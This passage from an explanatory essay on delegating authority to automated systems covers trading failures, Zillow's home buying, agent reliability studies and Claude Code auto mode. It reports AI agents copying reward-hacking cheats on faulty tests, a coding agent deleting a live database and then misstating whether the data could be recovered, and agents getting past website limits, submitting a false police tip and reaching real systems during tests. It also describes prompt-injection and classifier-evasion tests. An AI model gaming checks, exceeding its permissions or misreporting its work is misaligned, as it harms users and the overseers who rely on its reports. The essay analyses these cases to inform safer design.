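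An organisation can sometimes change a decision to make it safer to delegate. If the warehouse pays its supplier for the right to cancel within two days, the planner gains a fallback. Splitting one order for 2,400 cartons into six orders for 400 brings the first result sooner and limits the damage from a single mistake. Restricting the planner to three approved suppliers reduces the number of ways it can go wrong, though this helps little if all three use the same port.

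## When automated decisions change the environment they act in

Markets, rivals and other machines react to an automated system's decisions, unlike the terrain that Auto GCAS steers jets away from. The system's next decision then depends partly on those reactions. This feedback is useful in an insulin pump, where a dose lowers the glucose reading and the lower reading reduces the next dose. It causes problems when the reaction reinforces the original decision.

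Suppose the planner treats a rising paper price as a sign of a coming shortage and orders early. An extra order for 100 cartons pushes the price up slightly, so the planner orders g × 100 more, which pushes it up again. The total is

100 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 100 / (1 − g).

For one warehouse, g might be 0.04, so the total is 104 cartons, too small an increase to notice. But if 20 warehouses use the same planner and buy from the same paper mill, they all respond to the same price, so g is 0.8 and the total is 500 cartons. With 25 warehouses, g reaches 1, and the orders keep growing until the mill runs out or somebody steps in.

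Replaying last year's orders wouldn't reveal this problem, because in a replay the price stays the same whatever the planner orders. A trial in one warehouse wouldn't reveal it either.

Feedback loops like this one can cause a system that passed its tests to fail in use. Shared errors can do the same, when many copies of a system make the same mistake because they are built alike or copy each other. Opponents can also learn how a system behaves and change their own behaviour to exploit it.

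### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

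Linking sales to volume is normally cautious, since high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts quickly between them. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute. Selling 100 contracts then adds 500 to the volume, and the program sells 45 more in the next minute. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the program sells 108 more, and the selling keeps itself going. These figures are invented, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day.

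High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorbed some of the early sales. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. These traders often take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves. On a calm day this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds. On 6 May they were also selling off what they had bought, when other sellers were short of buyers.

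The fall spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Some came from stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance to sell automatically if a price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order.

The fund's program worked as designed, and a test against recorded prices would probably have revealed no fault in it.

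### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had a more ordinary software fault. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to market. On 1 August 2012, a new type of customer order activated a function on the eighth server. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003. It was meant to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the function since, so it kept sending orders.

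The router therefore kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold but didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem during trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

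The fund's selling program in 2010 responded to a signal that its own sales helped to inflate. Knight's router, by contrast, kept sending orders because another part of Knight's systems had registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on. Knight's trades still affected the market. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so Knight probably lost some of its money by trading at prices that its own orders had shifted.

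Both programs followed fixed rules, so they are examples of automation, not autonomy. Knight's accident was much easier to prevent. The SEC believes a second person checking the installation could have averted it, but the same kind of check on the fund's program would only have confirmed that it was selling 9% of volume.

### How a pause breaks the loop

At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. In testimony for the exchange, Duffy (2010) said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts.

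During such a pause, traders can enter and cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match them. Without trades, there is no new price to trigger stop-loss orders and no new volume for a selling program to follow. According to the IFM (2011), a financial education institute, the mechanism's purpose is to prevent stop-loss orders from executing at extreme prices. The pause also gives slower buyers time to respond.

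When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Its selling therefore wasn't enough to keep the price falling once buyers had returned. The timing is strong evidence that the pause brought them back, though a single case can't prove it.

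Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short trading pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening. They prefer this to taxing or limiting fast trading because they expect fast traders to pass the resulting costs on to everyone else.

A pause protects only the market it covers. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover, and the SEC later worked with the exchanges to introduce pauses for single stocks after large price moves. Pauses also work best when the shortage of buyers is temporary. If a company's shares are falling because it is bankrupt, they will fall again when trading resumes.

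Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but no software enforced it. The positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly over 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop could have ended the accident almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

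### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow had to wait months to see whether its price predictions were right. Through Zillow Offers, a service it started in 2018, the company bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

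Once a seller accepted an offer, Zillow was committed to buying the house, so a pricing error could lose it much more money than a wrong estimate on its website. Managers still decided how many homes to buy and how quickly. Zillow's published results don't show how freely staff could change individual offers, so we can't tell from them how much of the later loss the software caused.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reports. Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). That is about $31,000 per home bought, or around 8% of its average selling price. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, and announced it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter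 of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

A market-wide slowdown makes all the forecasts too high at once, so buying thousands of homes spread Zillow's risk less than it might seem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) writes that Zillow struggled to read the overheated pandemic market and overpaid for homes it would have to sell at a discount.

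The delay made this worse because, at its third-quarter pace, Zillow would have bought about 19,000 homes in the six months before it could check its first forecast against a sale price. It also lacked enough capacity to renovate and resell homes, so it held some for longer and had to rely on price forecasts even further ahead.

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and half the model's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Its average error on past sales is zero. But owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. Lowering all offers by $20,000 would only let it break even, unless owners will accept less for a quick sale. Zillow's results don't show how much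 it lost this way, but any company that makes offers to better-informed sellers has the same problem.

Zillow also had difficulty leaving the market. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Listing that many homes locally could have lowered their prices. The E-Mini was almost back to its earlier price by 3:08 p.m. on the day of the crash, but Zillow couldn't reverse its purchases that quickly.

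### How cheating spreads between AI agents

AI agents that read each other's work can copy each other's mistakes. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded.

The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether the automatic check had accepted them.

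Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with these results:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In networks of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In networks of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

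The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. One explanation for the copying is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. In another experiment, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass, which may be why rejecting it didn't stop them from copying it.

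A rough calculation shows how little the solo result says about a team. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93^16 ≈ 69%.

If 94% of the other agents cheat after seeing cheating, and 4% cheat otherwise, about 66% are expected to cheat in the next round. In Vaid's actual teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

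In the large networks, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the check had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of cheats among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The gap between 44% and 2% could partly reflect differences between the problems the networks worked on. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

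The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the check had accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings reach the team before then.

Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The difference was small when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

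Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one impossible test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real companies.

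Companies could easily create similar conditions. Suppose 20 warehouses let their planners read a shared log. One planner gets around its spending limit by splitting a large order into small ones, and the log marks them as approved. The other planners now have a method and a sign that the company allows it. Testing each planner separately would show only how often a planner uses this method without having seen it in the log.

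### Opponents who adapt

Vaid's agents copied their teammates without trying to defeat them, whereas an opponent in a conflict looks for patterns to exploit. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself.

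On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both actions took effect at the same time, so each model had to predict the other's move. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the side responsible knew that the change wasn't deliberate.

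At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because of a simulated accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

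The games show how predictions that have been reliable can fail against an opponent. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini noted that its opponent often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. With the deadline close, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Payne isn't sure whether GPT-5.2 had built up this reputation on purpose, but either way, the pattern Gemini relied on ended when it mattered most.

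A model's behaviour also depended heavily on the conditions of the game. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. It typically went no further than signalling with nuclear forces when there was no deadline, but threatened a strategic attack when there was one. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude used them by the fourth turn. An organisation that had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself, or only without deadlines, would have thought it was much more restrained than it was.

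These results are weak evidence of how real leaders would behave, since some of the aggression may have been good play under the game's rules. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Each player therefore had a reason to go one step further than it expected its opponent to go. Winning did not depend on how many people would have died. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again.

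No people played the same games, so Payne's rates have no human baseline. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. But the experts were taking part in an exercise and risked nothing by being wrong.

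Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the deadlines' effect. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so the more realistic worry is that they will advise people under the kind of time pressure that changed GPT-5.2's choices.

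### Fighting at machine speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want fast automated decisions. A missile may arrive before anyone can assess it, as with the Patriot batteries. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so it must operate alone or abort its mission. If a headquarters takes an hour to respond to an enemy that acts every minute, the situation will have changed by the time it responds.

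But much of this advantage depends on being faster than the other side. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains a lead, and both have less time to discover a mistake before the other reacts to it. They may still automate, for the same reason the two competing warehouses did.

Suppose two forces face each other during a crisis, and their leaders need two hours to arrange a conversation. Each exchange of moves carries a 1% chance that one side misreads the other and escalates. If people make the decisions, there is one exchange every half hour, so four in all. The chance of at least one such mistake is

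1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%.

If machines make one exchange a minute, there are 120, and the chance is

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%.

To be as safe as people over the two hours, the machines would have to misread each other about one-thirtieth as often as people do. They may achieve that rate when identifying aircraft. It is harder to show that they can when judging intentions, because crises are rare and each side hides its plans.

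Stanford FSI points out that an enemy may misinterpret even a plainly stated intention and escalate. In Payne's simulation, 86% of the games had at least one accident, which the other side could not distinguish from a deliberate attack. More time helps only if someone can use it to learn something new. Stanford FSI warns that oversight may be illusory when supervisors depend on the same inputs as the machine.

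States may see a benefit in giving up the chance to correct a mistake. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. That could deter an enemy who understands the system, but the reduced control would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

No authority can pause two armies the way an exchange can pause all its traders, so the armies would have to agree on a pause beforehand and trust each other to keep to it. Each side can still decide on its own which of its actions need machine speed. Shooting down an incoming missile can't wait, but retaliation can if the forces needed for it would survive the attack. Protecting those forces gives leaders time to find out whether the attack was real.

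## Software agents with open-ended tasks

Auto GCAS can only roll a jet upright and pull up, and a Waymo taxi can only drive within its service area. A software agent built on a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of actions. Someone gives it a goal, tools and permissions, and it can do anything the tools and permissions allow.

Suppose the company replaces its planner with such an agent. The goal is still to keep paper in stock as cheaply as possible, but the agent now has a web browser, the buyer's email account, a company card and a login for the stock database. It can use these to order paper, but it can also forward one supplier's confidential quote to another, sign up for a trade account with a monthly fee, or change the stock count to show a full shelf. Nobody designed it to do the last three or tested what happens when it does.

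Testing can't cover everything an agent might do. If an agent has 20 possible actions at each step and takes ten steps, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Most are harmless variations, but the company can test only a tiny share of them. An agent's permissions limit what it can do, but nobody knows in advance which situations it will meet within those limits. Engineers working on a self-driving taxi, by contrast, choose the operating conditions first and then test the car in them.

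### Accuracy and reliability

Developers usually publish one figure for an agent, the share of test tasks it completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured what that figure leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
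| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools and superficial changes | Made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded each task five ways |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail | Asked for its confidence after each task |
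| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | Had a language model check the agent's actions against a list of rules |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

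To score whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, they used

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Suppose two agents both complete 80% of tasks. One always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds four times out of five at every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A company can give the first agent the eight tasks and keep the other two for the buyer. With the second agent there are no safe tasks to pick out, and the chance that five in a row all go well is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

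Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible gains on GAIA.

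In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85. Reliability differs less than accuracy partly because of how it is scored. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the robustness score compares each agent only with its own normal performance, so even bad agents start high. Between the least and most accurate agents, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by about three-quarters for accuracy and by half for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to in the raw figures.

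Some parts of reliability have improved more than others. Most of the agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the task, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models broke the fewest rules, and the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

Newer models are also better calibrated, but a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to hand to a person. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 54%, and the best on this measure scores 75%. The company could save a lot by sending the planner's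 doubtful orders to the buyer, but with an agent at 54%, those orders would contain hardly more mistakes than a random selection.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.79 reliability on one set of tasks, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other.

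The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and there is some evidence that they differ from the models it covered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents use a simulator to work out how heat moves through a sample. The agents aren't told that the simulator may leave out some of the real physics. When it did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, while older models failed even at higher settings. One test of one skill can't overturn the Princeton results, but it suggests that they may not describe the best agents now in use.

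The Princeton team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers. A file in the agents' working directory contained them, and in many cases an agent with a web browser went straight to a site that hosted a copy of the test. GAIA's designers had chosen every task but hadn't anticipated every way an agent could get the answers. The Princeton team has closed both routes.

Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the airline set has only 26 tasks, so each one makes up almost 4% of its score. The researchers also ran each set with a single version of the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different version might have given different results.

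### Tasks whose results can be checked

An agent's inconsistency matters much less if somebody can check the result cheaply. Suppose an agent writes a working program 60% of the time, and a test reliably shows whether the program works. The agent can try again after each failure, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

Without the test, the company gets a working program 60% of the time but doesn't know which programs work. Checks also help developers train the model, because a program can automatically score the model's attempts at large numbers of tasks.

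Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Their evidence is an experiment in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so the two research groups are not independent.

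The experiment is better evidence that a chasm exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would take repeated tests over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. Agents have also done well at some long, messy tasks. In an April 2026 test reported by the news aggregator Up to Speed, an agent built an app and published it in Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. Part of that task, getting the app into the store, was easy to check, though.

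Retrying works only if failed attempts do no harm. An agent can cheaply write five versions of a program and keep the best, but it can't do the same with emails it sends to a supplier. The test used to judge the attempts also has to measure what the company wants. Vaid's agents passed a faulty test by cheating, and more attempts would only have given them more chances to cheat.

Most jobs mix both kinds of task. Warehouse staff can confirm within seconds that an order went through, and within days that the paper arrived. But they may not know whether the agent was right to sign a two-year contract with the supplier until the contract ends, and perhaps not even then, because they won't know what the other suppliers would have charged.

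### How much authority users grant

Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. That protection depends on people continuing to review the output. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, experienced users of Claude Code were about twice as likely as new users to let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

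Users also let the agent work for longer. Anthropic found that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from users' growing trust as well as from better models.

Anthropic concluded that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic compared the length of sessions with an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that involves tasks of about five hours. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. An agent that stops after 45 minutes may therefore have finished its task.

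Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show that formal settings understate how much control users have handed over. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything on a computer that the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

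### Approving each action by hand

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the strongest evidence so far against asking people to approve every step. In auto mode, a second program, called a classifier, checks each action before it happens and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August.

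Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, because if only 1% of the prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They apparently used their judgement much more when reviewing a whole plan than when deciding whether to run one more command.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much as Bainbridge would have expected from people watching a display on which little happens.

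The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they were using an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They would also have had to become more than six times as good to close the gap.

Keeping the person as a second check would have added very little in this experiment, because the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

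Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe from 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

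These are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still do serious harm in more sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions each way, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions each method produced or how many its systems flagged.

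Users also chose their own method in those months, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. People working on a live database may have preferred to approve each action, and a mistake there is more likely to be serious with either method. The figures therefore don't show that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. They are still evidence against the idea that manual approval keeps such harm rare. The experiment with testers, which used the same commands for both methods, suggests why.

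Outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. By the earlier rule of 3/n, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if every attempt counts as independent, and about 4% if only the scenarios do.

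Anthropic sells the product and commissioned or ran all of these tests, so independent replication would be valuable. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

If the classifier is much better than a person at judging single actions, people may respond by letting agents do more. Going by the experiment, 86.4% of dangerous commands get past a person and 11% get past the classifier. The classifier's advantage would disappear if users in auto mode let their agents attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions, for example by running them longer on riskier work. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users delivered about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase.

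### The permissions behind the failures

According to The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability*, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 after its user had told it not to make any changes, then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered. The agent could delete the data because it had permission to change the live system, and the ban existed only in its instructions. If its login had allowed it only to read the data, or to work on a copy, the same mistake would have done no lasting damage. The false information made things worse because the user needed to know at that moment whether the deletion was reversible.

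Anthropic reported a different group of failures in October 2026. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, some of them on sites run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through the cases:

| What happened | What the agent was able to do | The missing limit |
|---|---|---|
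| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Send forms on live websites | Its instructions didn't rule out sending forms |
| An unreleased model sent a real government form | Reach the real form when its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy | Nothing cut the test off from the real site |
| Haiku 4.5 sent forms it should have left unsent | Press the last button | Only an instruction to stop, which failed because the model expected another confirmation page |
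| Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server | Send its own requests to the server after the public tool gave an error | Nothing confined it to the tool's normal functions, and the server had a security flaw |
| Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the fee | Use access tokens that the sites send to every visitor | Nothing stopped it from querying the databases directly, and the sites didn't enforce the fee there |
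| Several models got around a limit on the length of web addresses | Use free services that shorten addresses | The limit didn't cover shortened addresses |

The police tip shows how little a list of prohibitions covers. Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In a police tip form, it wrote that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model was instructed not to create accounts or submit anything destructive. Neither rule clearly covered the tip, because the form needs no account and text in a form doesn't look destructive. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but the police could not have known that.

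In most of the other cases, an obstacle kept the agent from finishing its task in the normal way, so it found another way. Anthropic calls this persistence. The same behavior is useful when a supplier's website is down and the agent finds the order form elsewhere. In the Mythos 5 case with a local government's property map, the task was only to identify where a photograph was taken, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The agent couldn't click on the map as a person would, so it took the access tokens and queried the map's server directly, a step that few people who approved the task would have expected.

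Persistence can also weaken automated review. Suppose an agent in auto mode tries a dangerous action, and each time the classifier blocks it, the agent tries another one that is just as dangerous. If the classifier catches 89% of them independently, the chance that one gets through before the third block returns control to the user is

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%.

Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block. In one case at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. The calculation applies to an agent that doesn't switch to a safer method after a block. Treating the classifier's errors as independent is also generous, since a classifier that misjudges one route may misjudge similar ones.

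Instructing an agent to attack a practice target is safe only if the agent can reach nothing else. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and a partner were testing how well models could break into computer systems. Everyone believed the test environment was isolated, but a misunderstanding between the two had left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic explains that the models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse in its public products.

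None of this shows how often agents go wrong. Anthropic found the October cases by searching records of its tests, and the published accounts don't give the total number of runs. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but that was partly due to luck or other people's precautions, since the Philadelphia police's system marked the false tip as spam.

Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable, and US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. If a warehouse took that long to discover that its agent was sending false complaints to a supplier, it might already have lost the supplier. Checking whether the shelves were full wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent could meet that goal while sending the complaints.

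Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has moved some tests to offline copies of websites, stopped running others, and severely restricted what models can do with its tool for fetching web pages. An offline copy works for a test, but the warehouse's agent needs the supplier's real website to buy paper, so the company has to give it access and limit what it can do there.

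## Rules for deciding how much authority to give

A company that lets an agent use a supplier's real website has to decide what the agent may do there without asking. The delegation rule could settle this if the company knew how often the agent and the buyer would be wrong. But the company has few results for a new agent, and none for conditions the agent hasn't met. Several authors have therefore proposed sorting decisions by features that a manager can judge in advance.

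### Four ways to sort decisions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from CISR, a business research centre at MIT, uses a decision's ambiguity and risk to determine how much authority to give AI. A decision is more ambiguous the less clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision would do, including how hard it would be to reverse.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
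| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns | Consequential: automate within limits, while people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: people and AI experiment together | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

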